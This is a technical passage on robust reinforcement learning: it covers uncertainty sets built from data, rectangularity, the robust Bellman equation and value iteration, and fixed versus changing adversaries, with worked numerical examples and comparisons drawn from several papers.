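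The proof doesn't depend on π* being the best policy. If the set contains the true model, the worst-case values of all policies are valid lower bounds simultaneously, so the planner can compare every policy and choose the one with the highest bound. This removes the optimizer's curse from the promised value, since z* exceeds the true value of π* with probability at most δ. The snapshot policy's worst-case value over the same set is also a valid lower bound, but it can't be higher than z*.

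The guarantee often holds with probability above 1 − δ, because the policy's value can be higher under a model outside the set than under the worst model inside it. If the set for q is [0.01, 0.08] and the true q is 0.005, the set excludes the true model, but the policy still achieves at least the guaranteed value.

The promise has several limits:

- It concerns the expected return. A traveller who takes the short road at q = 0.01 may still lose 50.
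- The probability describes the method over many possible data sets. It doesn't mean that one particular set, already computed, contains the truth with probability 1 − δ.
- It says nothing about whether π* earns more than the snapshot policy under the true model.
- If the set misses the truth, there is no lower limit on the loss apart from the limits of the problem itself.

The last of these is the most serious. Suppose last summer's records give the set [0, 0.04] for q. The short road is worth at least 7.6 over this set, so the maximin traveller takes it. If rain has since raised q to 0.5, the road is worth −20. The calculation was correct, and the 95% may have been right for last summer, but the set no longer contains the true value of q.

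### Building the set from data

Suppose an agent has taken action a in state s n times. Let p̂ be the observed distribution over m possible next states. The L1 ball around it contains every distribution p with

Σ | p(s′) − p̂(s′) | ≤ ε

To choose ε, note that the L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which p̂ exceeds p on any group of next states. For one fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expectation, puts the chance of an excess of ε/2 or more at no more than exp(−nε²/2). There are 2ᵐ − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. The chance that the ball misses the truth is therefore at most (2ᵐ − 2) exp(−nε²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives

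ε = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2)/δ ) )

With five next states, 200 samples and δ = 0.05, the radius is √(0.01 × ln 600), or about 0.25. Increasing the number of samples to 800 halves the radius to about 0.13.

For example, suppose the five next states have values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and observed frequencies of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The estimated average is 4. A radius of 0.25 lets the adversary move about 12.6% of the probability, because the L1 distance counts both what one state loses and what another gains. Moving it from the best states to the worst lowers the average to 3.04. With 800 samples, the worst-case average is 3.49.

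A rarely tried action has a larger ball of possible models, and so a larger deduction from its value. The maximin planner therefore tends to prefer well-tested actions, unlike a snapshot planner.

The calculation covers one state-action pair, but the guarantee requires the set to contain the true distributions for all pairs at once. With 1,000 pairs, each ball can have only a 0.05/1,000 chance of missing its true distribution if the chance of any miss is to stay at 5%. At 200 samples per pair, this correction raises the radius modestly, from 0.25 to 0.36. A planner who instead gives each pair its own 95% ball may have dozens of misses.

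The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives another kind of ball:

D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′)/p̂(s′) ) ≤ t

Iyengar sets t using a large-sample approximation, so the 95% confidence level is only approximate. For m = 5 states, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom is 9.49, and dividing by 2n gives t ≈ 0.024 at n = 200 samples. Every distribution in this ball is within an L1 distance of about 0.22 of the estimate, so the set is somewhat tighter than the L1 ball.

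The KL ball has an awkward property. If an outcome never occurred in the data, p̂ gives it probability zero, and so does every model in the ball. Reversing the arguments, to D(p̂‖p) ≤ t, avoids this. Nilim and El Ghaoui derive the reversed version from the likelihood of the data. The difference matters for a traveller who knows of 200 crossings without a failure. At δ = 0.05, and assuming that q does not change, the sets give:

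| Set | Highest q | Worst value of short road | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | 0.096 | 4.2 | long road |
| KL ball, D(p‖p̂) | 0 | 10 | short road |
| Reversed KL ball, D(p̂‖p) | 0.010 | 9.4 | short road |
| Exact one-sided limit | 0.015 | 9.1 | short road |

The sets lead to different choices of road, even though they all use the same 200 crossings and the same nominal 95% level. The L1 ball is much too cautious here because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that failures are rare. Both KL balls are too small. If the true q is 0.012, there is about a 9% chance of seeing no failures in 200 crossings, and both balls would then exclude the true q. With only two outcomes, the exact calculation is easy and clearly the best choice.

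A third option is a ball in Wasserstein distance. With a radius of 0.1 and distances in metres, the adversary can move 10% of the probability by one metre or 1% by ten metres. The ball can include distributions that give probability to outcomes that never occurred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the alternative when the nominal model assigns zero probability to a relevant outcome. A Wasserstein ball suits a robot whose position errors are usually small, but it needs a meaningful distance between states.

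Separate intervals for each probability are easier to explain to an engineer than the L1 ball, but looser. In the example with five next states, the worst average would be 2.68 instead of 3.04 with intervals from Hoeffding's inequality at the same joint confidence. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that interval models can lead to very conservative policies. Iyengar advises against such sets, arguing that choosing their size from data is nearly impossible. That seems too strong, since the intervals here came from the same inequality as the L1 ball.

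Some sets are based on more than counts. Nilim and El Ghaoui let a planner add prior knowledge as imaginary observations, or replace the ball with a short list of scenarios. Economists sometimes choose the radius based on how easily a statistical test could distinguish the worst model from the nominal one.

### A radius that grows with time

All these data-based radii shrink as observations accumulate, because they measure uncertainty about a fixed model. A radius that accounts for drift grows with the time since the snapshot. If transition probabilities change by at most Lₚ per step in Wasserstein distance, the true distribution k steps after the snapshot lies in a ball of radius kLₚ around the snapshot distribution, so the planner needs a larger set for each later step.

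When the snapshot is also an estimate, the two radii add up:

radius after k steps = radius from data + k · Lₚ

Suppose 200 crossings, all made just before the traveller sets out, give an estimate of q = 0.02. The L1 method allows an error of 0.096 in q, and three steps of drift at up to 0.02 per step add 0.06, for a total of 0.156. With 800 crossings the total falls to 0.108, but more crossings can't bring it below the 0.06 that comes from drift.

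A single snapshot also contains no information about Lₚ. The planner has to get Lₚ from past changes or from knowledge of the crossing, such as how fast its ropes rot. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that accurate confidence sets are much easier to develop for a model that stays fixed, and that estimating a meaningful set for changing transition probabilities is difficult. They build their own sets as if the model were fixed. So the 95% confidence level of a radius estimated from data does not cover drift, and a guarantee based on a guessed Lₚ is only as reliable as the guess.

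Suppose the traveller at the fork knows that q is exactly 0.02 today and can drift by at most 0.02 per step. Since q can't be negative, it lies in [0, 0.04] after one step, [0, 0.06] after two and [0, 0.08] at the crossing. The short road is worth 10 − 60 × 0.08 = 5.2 at worst. The long road is worth 7 whatever q is, so z* = 7 and the maximin traveller takes the long road. The snapshot traveller estimates that the short road is worth 8.8 and takes it.

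If q reaches 0.08, the long road yields 1.8 more than the short one. If q stays at 0.02, it yields 1.8 less, and if q falls to 0, it yields 3 less. A traveller who thought every value in the range equally likely would take the short road and expect to earn 7.6. The case for the long road therefore depends on the claims that no such probabilities are available and that a guaranteed 7 is worth more than a chance of 8.8.

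The answer also depends on the drift limit. If the limit is 0.01 per step, q can reach at most 0.05 and the two roads tie at 7. With any lower limit, the maximin traveller takes the short road, as the snapshot traveller does.

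## Which worst cases can be computed

On the short road, the worst model is easy to find because it has the highest failure rate. In a larger problem, the adversary sets thousands of probabilities, and lowering the return may require raising some and lowering others. The difficulty of finding the worst combination depends less on the number of probabilities than on how the uncertainty set restricts their joint values.

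### Why general sets are hard

Half of the robust problem is to fix a policy π and find its lowest return R(π, P) over the set 𝒫. Grand-Clément proves that this is NP-hard, even if 𝒫 is a convex region with flat faces and the agent has only one action. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Ordinary planning, which fixes P and finds the best π, is easy, even though the formula for the return treats policy and model in much the same way.

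The proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and co-authors, starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given a map of n places joined by one-way streets, is there a round trip that visits every place exactly once? This problem is known to be NP-hard, and the proof turns any such map into a worst-case question:

- Each place is a state, and each step follows a street. The agent has no choices to make.
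- The agent starts at home. It earns 1 at every step it spends there and nothing elsewhere.
- The uncertainty set contains every transition model that uses only existing streets and in which the probabilities of arriving at a place, summed over all the places the agent could come from, add up to 1.

The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home, but the condition on arrivals makes the agent spend equal time at all the places it keeps visiting, so the average gap between visits home is at most n steps. For a given average gap, discounting makes irregular visits worth more than regular ones. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), with equality only if the agent comes home exactly every n steps.

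A round trip through all n places achieves the minimum. Conversely, suppose some model achieves it. By a theorem of Birkhoff, that model is a weighted mix of deterministic models, each of which sends different places to different destinations. In each of these, the loop through home must include all n places, because a shorter loop would sometimes bring the agent home early. The worst return therefore equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when such a round trip exists.

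With four places and γ = 0.9, a full round trip gives a return of 2.91. Jumping to a random place at every step (possibly the same one) also brings the agent home every four steps on average, but the return is 3.25. If the streets form only two separate loops of two places each, the return is 5.26. A method that always computed the worst return quickly could also be used to tell quickly whether a map has a round trip.

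### Sets that let the adversary choose state by state

An ordinary planner can choose its action in each state independently. The adversary on the street map can't choose transition probabilities this way, because raising the probability of reaching a place from one state requires lowering it from another. With a rectangular set, the adversary can also choose independently in each state.

A set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if it is a product 𝒫 = ×ₛ 𝒫ₛ, where 𝒫ₛ contains the allowed transition probabilities out of state s for all its actions together. It is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs, 𝒫 = ×ₛₐ 𝒫ₛₐ. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

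To test a set, take any two models in it and swap their transition probabilities for a single state. If the result can fall outside the set, the set is not s-rectangular. Swapping the probabilities for a single state and action tests for sa-rectangularity. Some small examples:

| Uncertainty set | s-rectangular | sa-rectangular |
|---|---|---|
| Two crossings at different states, each with any failure rate from 0.02 to 0.08 | yes | yes |
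| The same two crossings, with equal failure rates | no | no |
| One state with two doors, and a prize behind the left one with probability p and behind the right one with probability 1 − p | yes | no |
| A separate L1 ball for each state and action | yes | yes |
| One L1 budget per state, shared by its actions | yes | no |
| Two places where the agent stays put or switches, with arrival probabilities at each place adding up to 1 | no | no |

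The second set contains the failure rates (0.02, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.08), but taking the first crossing's rate from the first pair and the second crossing's rate from the second pair gives (0.02, 0.08), which is outside the set. In the last example, one model keeps the agent where it is and another always moves it to the other place. Using the first model at place one and the second at place two sends the agent to place one from both places, so the probabilities of arriving there from each place add up to 2.

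Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the earlier theory of sa-rectangular sets to s-rectangular ones.

### The robust Bellman equation

With an s-rectangular set, finding the worst model for a fixed policy becomes an ordinary MDP, with the adversary as its decision maker. The states are the same. In state s the adversary's "action" is to pick a member of 𝒫ₛ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The Bellman equation for this MDP gives the worst-case value of the policy:

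v(s) = min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

To find the maximin policy, the agent chooses its action probabilities in each state to make the right-hand side as large as possible. If the set is sa-rectangular, every action has its own separate minimum. Mixing actions then only averages these minima, which can't beat the largest of them, so the equation simplifies to

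V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σₛ′ p(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with one extra minimum.

The equation has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side brings any two guesses closer together. If guesses V and W differ by at most D in every state, then for a fixed action and distribution p, the right-hand sides differ by at most γD, since p averages the differences and γ shrinks them. Now let p be the worst distribution for W. Under p, V gives at most γD more than W does, and V's own worst distribution gives V a value no higher than p does. V's minimum over distributions therefore exceeds W's by at most γD, and by symmetry W's exceeds V's by at most γD. The same reasoning applies to the maximum over actions, so each application multiplies the largest difference by at most γ.

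Robust value iteration uses this fact:

1. Start with any values, such as V = 0 everywhere.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒫ₛₐ that gives the lowest expected reward plus discounted next value.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these minima among its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a sweep. Every value is then within ε of the solution.
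5. In each state, choose the action with the highest minimum.

According to Grand-Clément, the resulting policy's worst-case value is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, his bounds give at most 70 sweeps and a loss of at most 0.18.

Only step 2 differs from ordinary value iteration. Suppose an action leads to next states worth 10, 5 and 0 with estimated probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Ignoring the immediate reward and the discount, the expected value is 8. An L1 radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move half that much probability, 0.1. Moving it from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value most. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 7. If another action were worth 7.5 with certainty, a robust planner would choose it, but an ordinary planner would not.

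With a larger radius, the adversary may take all the probability from the best state and then take some from the second best. At a radius of 1.6, it moves all 0.7 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, which leaves a value of 0.5. So for an L1 ball, step 2 requires little more than sorting the next states by value.

The chosen action can change late in robust value iteration. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 a day if it runs fast, with an estimated 10% chance each day of breaking for good, or 0.45 a day if it runs slowly, without risk. For γ = 0.9, the nominal model gives a value of 5.26 for running fast and 4.5 for running slowly. An L1 radius of 0.1 for the fast setting raises the worst-case chance of a breakdown to 15%, which lowers the value of running fast to 4.26. Starting from V = 0, robust value iteration selects the fast setting for the first 12 sweeps, because the estimated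 value of a working machine is still too low to justify giving up immediate reward to avoid a breakdown. From the 13th sweep on, it selects the slow setting, and the value converges to 4.5.

Other standard methods work less well for robust MDPs. Robust policy iteration has to solve the adversary's whole MDP each time it improves the policy. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs efficiently, but the version Grand-Clément derives for sa-rectangular sets with flat faces needs separate variables for every deterministic policy, and a problem with 100 states and five actions has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ such policies.

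### Which policies suffice

For a closed sa-rectangular set, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. For a closed, convex s-rectangular set, some policy that depends only on the current state is still optimal, but it may have to be randomised.

The two-door example shows why. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, always opening the same door guarantees nothing, while tossing a fair coin guarantees a one-half chance of the prize. The coin toss for Ellsberg's urn B is the same hedge. An sa-rectangular set would let the adversary leave both doors empty, so the coin toss would not help.

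The best policy can require irrational probabilities. In an example from Grand-Clément with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½, it chooses one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This guarantees a return of 0.85, whereas always choosing the same action guarantees 0. The number of actions the agent needs to mix in a state is at most one more than the number of independent unknowns there. Randomising may be hard to justify to the people affected. In a hospital, for example, two patients in the same condition could receive different treatments by chance.

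Without convexity, an agent can do better by remembering the past. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, so the prize is always behind the same door, and the agent returns to the doors every second step and collects any prize one step after choosing. For γ = 0.9, tossing a coin every time guarantees a return of 2.37. An agent with a memory can toss the coin once, see whether it won, and choose the right door from then on, which guarantees 4.29.

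Adding all the values of p between 0 and 1 makes the set convex but removes this advantage. At p = ½ the prize is placed at random each time, so there is nothing to learn and no policy can earn more than 2.37. A planner that adds all the intermediate cases between a few scenarios to simplify the calculation may therefore lose the benefit of learning which scenario is true.

### Why rectangularity is hard to avoid

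Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this condition can barely be relaxed. If a closed convex uncertainty set is not s-rectangular, then for some choice of policy, rewards, discount factor and starting distribution, the solution of the Bellman equation for that policy differs from the policy's true worst-case value.

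An example with two crossings in the same storm illustrates the main step of the argument. Each crossing has a failure rate between 0.02 and 0.08, and because they share the storm, the two rates always add up to 0.10. A traveller starts at one of the crossings at random and loses 1 if it fails, and nothing after that counts. The expected loss is 0.05 under every model in the set, but the Bellman equation gives 0.08 because it takes the worst rate at each crossing separately.

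The two answers agree for every choice of rewards only if, for each choice, a single model is worst in every state at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this simultaneous solvability and prove that for closed convex sets it is equivalent to s-rectangularity. Without convexity, the Bellman equation can give the right answer even when the set is not rectangular. One example is the set containing the four corners of a square and its centre, because the centre is never the only worst point.

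Grand-Clément proves a similar result about policies. If there are at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only closed convex sets with the following property: for every choice of rewards and discount factor, there is a single policy that is optimal from every starting distribution.

These theorems apply only to methods that must work for every reward function. A particular problem with a non-rectangular set may still be easy to solve, and approximate algorithms exist for harder ones.

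### Worst cases that could never occur together

Rectangular sets are convenient, but they let the adversary combine worst cases from different states even when those cases could never occur together. Suppose the traveller must now pass both crossings to earn 10 and loses 50 if either fails. In the real worst case, the storm hits one crossing with full force, so the chance of getting through both is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%, and the expected return is 4.10. Robust value iteration uses a failure rate of 0.08 at both crossings, which lowers the chance to about 85% and the expected return to 0.78.

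If another route gives a certain reward of 3, the robust planner takes it. This is a mistake under every model in the original set, because the crossings are worth at least 1.10 more wherever the storm hits. The error grows with the number of crossings. With ten crossings and a storm that can hit only one, the chance of getting through is at least 77%, but a planner that assumes the storm can hit all ten calculates a worst-case chance of 43%.

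Robust value iteration also converges for non-rectangular sets, because the contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity. Convergence therefore does not show that the set is rectangular. When it is not, the algorithm finds the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The result is a valid lower bound on the true worst-case value, but it may be far too low.

Similar pessimism arises even when no physical cause links the states. If the estimates for 1,000 state-action pairs come from separate data, some will be too high and others too low. A rectangular set lets the adversary push all 1,000 in the harmful direction at once, which is extremely unlikely to match the actual errors. (Whether the adversary may also change the model from one step to the next is a separate question.)

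### Shared factors and budgets

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose sets in which different states share the same sources of uncertainty. In medicine, for example, a patient's chances of getting better or worse in different states of health depend on common causes such as genetics. They write each next-state distribution as a mix of r common distributions, called factors:

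P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ(s′)

The weights uᵢ are known and add up to 1, while the factors wᵢ are uncertain. If the set can tie the factors to one another, this form covers every possible uncertainty set, because each state-action pair can have a factor of its own. The problem is then as hard as before. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore assume that each factor varies independently within its own set 𝒲ᵢ, a condition they call r-rectangularity. With rewards that do not depend on the next state, each sweep of value iteration has two parts:

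βᵢ = min over w in 𝒲ᵢ of Σₛ′ w(s′) V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ ( r(s, a) + γ Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) βᵢ )

This takes r minimisations per sweep instead of one for each state-action pair, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

They also let the adversary move each probability in a factor by at most τ from its estimate, with a budget of √S · τ for the factor's total deviation, where S is the number of states. The budget is there because independent errors rarely all reach their limits together. With ten states and τ = 0.09, the deviations can total 0.28 instead of 0.90. For comparison, they build an s-rectangular set with the same limit τ and a budget of √(S · A) · τ per state, shared by its A actions.

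They tried both sets on two problems. In the first, a machine passes through eight stages of wear and two kinds of repair, and the owner can repair it or leave it alone. In the second, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient with five possible states of health, plus death. The table shows worst-case returns, scaled so that the nominal policy (the best one for the nominal model) has a return of 100 under that model.

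| Problem | Policy | Uncertainty set | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | nominal | factor | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Machine | nominal | s-rectangular | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Machine | maximin | s-rectangular | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |
| Patient | nominal | factor | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Patient | nominal | s-rectangular | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Patient | maximin | factor | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
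| Patient | maximin | s-rectangular | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |

At the largest radius, the nominal policy for the machine has a worst case of 90.04 under the factor set and 85.46 under the s-rectangular set. Goyal and Grand-Clement take such gaps as evidence that factor sets are less conservative. For the machine, though, the maximin policy for the factor set is the nominal policy, so using that set improves the calculated guarantee without changing what the owner does. The s-rectangular set has a different maximin policy, which at τ = 0.09 raises the worst case by 1.16 and earns 97.81 under the nominal model.

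Robustness matters more for the patient, where model errors within the set can reduce the return by about two thirds. Even there, the maximin policy for the factor set raises the worst-case return by only 0.93 at τ = 0.09 and lowers the return under the nominal model to 92.92.

The sets are also not directly comparable, because neither problem's factor set is contained in its s-rectangular counterpart and the budgets differ. Against a deterministic policy, the adversary in the s-rectangular set can use a state's whole budget on the one action the policy takes. For the machine at τ = 0.09, that budget is 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a factor.

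Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved a theorem that further undermines the original interpretation. If rewards do not depend on the next state, as in both of these problems, a policy's worst case over a factor set equals its worst case over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. This is because the formula for βᵢ involves only the factor and the values V, so the same wᵢ is worst wherever that factor appears, and the adversary would gain nothing by setting it differently in different states. The machine's gap of 4.58 points must therefore come from how far the two sets let each state's own probabilities vary, not from ruling out impossible combinations across states.

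Links between states can matter when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose two states share one unknown next-state distribution over A and B, and the first state gives a reward for moving to A while the second gives one for moving to B. The adversary can't make both A and B unlikely, but the Bellman equation allows it to, so the method no longer gives the right answer. In an ordinary MDP, the planner could avoid this problem by averaging the reward over next states in advance, but here that average depends on the unknown model.

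Factor sets may still help with estimation, because data from all the states that share a factor can help estimate it. This may justify a smaller set than each state's data would alone.

To rule out impossible combinations, the calculation must track what the adversary has already done. In the storm example, the state only needs to include whether the storm has struck. At the second crossing, the road is worth 8.8 if the storm has already hit the first one and 5.2 if it has not. If the storm hits the first crossing, the value there is 0.92 × 8.8 − 0.08 × 50 = 4.10. If it hits the second instead, the value at the first is 0.98 × 5.2 − 0.02 × 50, which is also 4.10. The true worst case is therefore worth 4.10, so the traveller correctly turns down the sure 3.

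Mannor, Mebel and Xu developed a general class of sets with this kind of memory, called k-rectangular, for problems with a fixed number of steps. The best policies for such sets can depend on the history, but Grand-Clément and colleagues note that enlarging the state makes them efficient to compute. Allowing one storm doubles the number of states, and allowing up to k storms multiplies it by k + 1. A traveller who has choices to make along the way can use the enlarged state only if they can tell whether a storm has already struck.

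## A fixed unknown model or one that keeps changing

A road with two crossings in the same storm is worth at least 4.10, because the storm can't hit both crossings with full force. Robust value iteration gives only 0.78. That is the correct worst case if the storm moves to the second crossing while the traveller is walking there, because each crossing then has a failure rate of 0.08 when the traveller steps onto it. The uncertainty set is the same as before, but the adversary can now choose again at every step.

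Iyengar calls the adversary's model static if the same unknown distribution applies every time the agent takes a given action in a given state, and dynamic if the distribution may differ each time. A static adversary represents estimation error, and a dynamic one represents drift. Iyengar intended the theory for estimation error, as a passage quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) confirms. But the robust Bellman equation doesn't require the adversary to repeat an earlier choice, so it isn't obvious which of the two problems the equation solves.

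### What the adversary knows

An adversary who can change the model may know more or less about the agent when doing so. Grand-Clément distinguishes three timings. In all of them the adversary knows the agent's policy and remembers the past, and picks the probabilities for the current step:

- after seeing the current state and the agent's action,
- after seeing the state but before the agent acts, or
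- before seeing the state, which means picking the probabilities for every state at once.

In the previous section's example, where a prize is behind one of two doors, an adversary who sees the agent's choice can always move the prize to the other door, so the agent never wins. If the adversary has to place the prize first, the agent can win half the time by tossing a coin to choose a door.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a more practical example. A shop orders stock each day without knowing the demand. An adversary who sees the order can follow every large order with low demand and every small one with high demand. An adversary who sees only the stock level can't do this, and is a more realistic assumption if customers don't know what the shop has ordered. The difference disappears if the shop's policy is deterministic,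 because an adversary who knows the policy and the stock level also knows the order.

An adversary who sees the current state needs to choose probabilities only for that state. A rule linking them to the probabilities in other states has no effect, because the adversary can choose again when the agent reaches those states. The original set 𝒫 therefore gives the same problem as its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The extension is s-rectangular if the adversary sees only the state, and sa-rectangular if the adversary also sees the action. For the two crossings, it contains every pair of failure rates between 0.02 and 0.08, whether or not they add up to 0.10.

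### Why change gains nothing in a rectangular set

Let κ be the adversary's rule for choosing probabilities, and call a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state. Grand-Clément proves that for a closed set 𝒫 and an adversary who sees the state, with or without the action,

max over all π of min over κ of R(π, κ) = max over stationary π of min over P in Rec(𝒫) of R(π, P)

where Rec(𝒫) is the matching rectangular extension. The agent gains nothing from memory, and the adversary gains nothing from changing the model.

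Against a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so it can do as much harm by choosing the same distribution on every visit to a state as by changing its choice over time.

Let V be the solution of the robust Bellman equation, and suppose the agent follows the policy that attains the maximum in it. Whatever distribution the adversary picks, the expected reward plus the discounted V of the next state is then at least V of the current state. Adding this up over all steps gives an expected return of at least V(s) from the starting state s. An adversary who knows the agent's policy and the history also knows the agent's action probabilities at each step. The adversary can pick the worst distribution for those probabilities every time, which keeps the expected return at or below V(s) even if the agent remembers the full history.

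The right-hand side of the formula restricts the agent to stationary policies. In the static problem, the agent may also use memory, which can make a difference. If the adversary sees the action, the static problem over the sa-rectangular extension always has the same value as the problem against the adversary, and some stationary policy solves both. If the adversary sees only the state, the same is true of the s-rectangular extension, provided it is convex.

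So for a set that is already sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex, robust value iteration solves the estimation problem and the drift problem at once. A planner with scarce data might allow each crossing any failure rate from 0.02 to 0.08. The resulting guarantee also holds if the rates fluctuate within that range from day to day, but it doesn't cover a rate that drifts out of the range.

These results are for discounted returns. For the long-run average reward per step, *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows that fixed and history-dependent adversaries are still equivalent for sa-rectangular sets. With s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy may not exist.

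### An adversary who cannot see the state

The weather affects all crossings at once, wherever the traveller is, much like an adversary who moves before seeing the state. If the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, this adversary can do as much harm as one who sees the state, because it can prepare the worst distribution for each state separately. For other sets, either half of the theorem can fail.

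In Grand-Clément's example, the agent starts in the first of two states, has no choice of action, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends the agent to the first state, and another always sends it to the second. The uncertainty set contains these two models and all mixtures of them. The adversary alternates between the two pure models so that the agent moves at every step, and the agent's return is zero.

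No fixed model comes close to this. If a model sends the agent to the first state with probability λ, the chance of staying put is λ at the first step and λ² + (1 − λ)² at each later one. For γ = 0.9 the return is

λ + 9 ( λ² + (1 − λ)² )

which is never below 4.99. A planner who checks only fixed models would therefore promise about half of the highest possible return of 10, when the true guarantee against change is nothing. The adversary doesn't need to see the agent to do this, because the starting state is known and every move is certain.

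When moves are uncertain, the adversary has to act on a belief about where the agent is. The adversary's problem is then a partially observable MDP, which is well studied but harder to solve, and the agent may need a policy that changes over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the adversary doesn't know which of two states the agent starts in but can work out its position from then on. The best policy picks one action with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 afterwards, which guarantees 0.3125, compared with 0.30 for the best stationary policy.

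### What learning is worth

The example with two doors and a prize also shows how much guaranteed return a planner loses by allowing for arbitrary change. With γ = 0.9 and a visit to the doors every second step, choosing a door by coin toss guarantees an expected return of 2.37 however the prize moves. If the prize never moves, an agent that learns from its first visit is guaranteed an expected return of 4.29.

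Now suppose the prize moves once, from the left door to the right, after the first visit. The agent stays with the left door if it chose that door and won, and switches to it if it chose the right door and lost. Either way, it picks the wrong door on every later visit, and its expected return is 0.45.

A more alert agent always goes where the prize was last time. If the prize moves once, this agent misses it on only one visit and earns 3.56. But if the prize moves after every visit, this agent also earns 0.45. The coin toss earns 2.37 however the prize moves, and no policy guarantees more against an adversary who can change the model freely, because the agent can't infer the prize's current location from earlier visits.

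| Behaviour of the prize | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Always behind the same unknown door | 4.29 |
| Behind the left door with a fixed unknown probability p | 2.37 |
| Can move before each choice | 2.37 |
| Can move after each choice | 0 |

The second row shows why the convexity condition is needed. When the set includes p = ½, a fixed model can be as hard to exploit as one in which an adversary keeps moving the prize.

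Learning can still be useful when the set is convex. If p is fixed, the agent that commits after its first visit has a guarantee of 2.37, the same as the coin toss, because its worst case is p = ½. At p = 0.9 it earns 3.60, while the coin toss still earns 2.37. It does at least as well as the coin toss under every fixed model, although the two are equal under the maximin criterion. If p can change, its guarantee falls to 0.45. The planner therefore has to know whether p can change to choose between these policies, even when the maximin value is the same in both cases.

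Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary know, whether the set is convex, and whether the agent may randomise. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value in 31 of them. In the other five, the agent can use more information than the adversary and can use it to learn about the adversary's choice. Sometimes knowing the current time step is enough. In one example with two possible models, the best stationary policy guarantees a value of 1, but a policy that tries one action at the first step, the other at the second, and then mixes them guarantees 1.2.

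With a fixed model and an unlimited horizon, learning can remove the need for rectangular sets. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) prove that a learning policy is maximin-optimal for long-run average reward if its average loss per step, compared with the best policy for the true model, shrinks to zero under every model in the set. Such a policy earns the same long-run average as if the agent had known the true model from the start. If the prize never moves, the agent wins on almost every visit instead of half of them.

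The result requires that the agent can recover from its experiments, unlike a traveller who can test a crossing only by risking a fatal fall. Wang and Si assume, roughly, that for any two states that matter in the long run, some policy leads from one to the other. They also construct a case without such a condition in which every policy keeps losing at a constant rate.

Their learning policies can also do badly for a long time because they never stop experimenting, and their total shortfall against the guaranteed average grows without limit. Wang and Si therefore propose a policy that starts with the best plan for the worst model and tests whether the data fit that model. It switches to learning only if the test rejects that model. This keeps the total shortfall bounded.

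Learning can seriously hurt an agent's performance if the agent wrongly assumes that the model is fixed. In *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) trained one investment policy in a simulator where an asset's unknown average return stayed fixed during each run, and another in a simulator where it kept changing. They tested both policies on an asset whose average return switched from high to low. The policy trained on fixed averages earned more before the switch, but afterwards old observations kept misleading it. Over the whole test, the policy trained on changing averages did substantially better. Both policies maximise expected utility over the possible parameter values rather than utility in the worst case, but the policy trained on fixed averages fails in the same way as the agent that commits to a door.

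The choice between the two assumptions depends on why the model is uncertain. According to Wang and colleagues, a fixed adversary is suitable if the real environment is an MDP with the same states but unknown probabilities. If hidden variables affect the outcome, such as rain upstream that the traveller can't see, the environment looks history-dependent to the agent, and an adversary that can react to the history may be the better choice.

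### Why slow drift fits neither case

Real environments usually change gradually. A rope, for example, rots over weeks and doesn't become sound again overnight. If the model can change only by a limited amount at each step, each choice the adversary makes restricts its next one.

Suppose the failure rates of the two crossings always add up to 0.10, and each rate can change by only a limited amount in the one step between the crossings. The traveller doesn't know the starting rates.

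| Largest change per step | Worst expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.10 |
| 0.01 | 3.54 |
| 0.02 | 2.99 |
| 0.06 or more | 0.78 |

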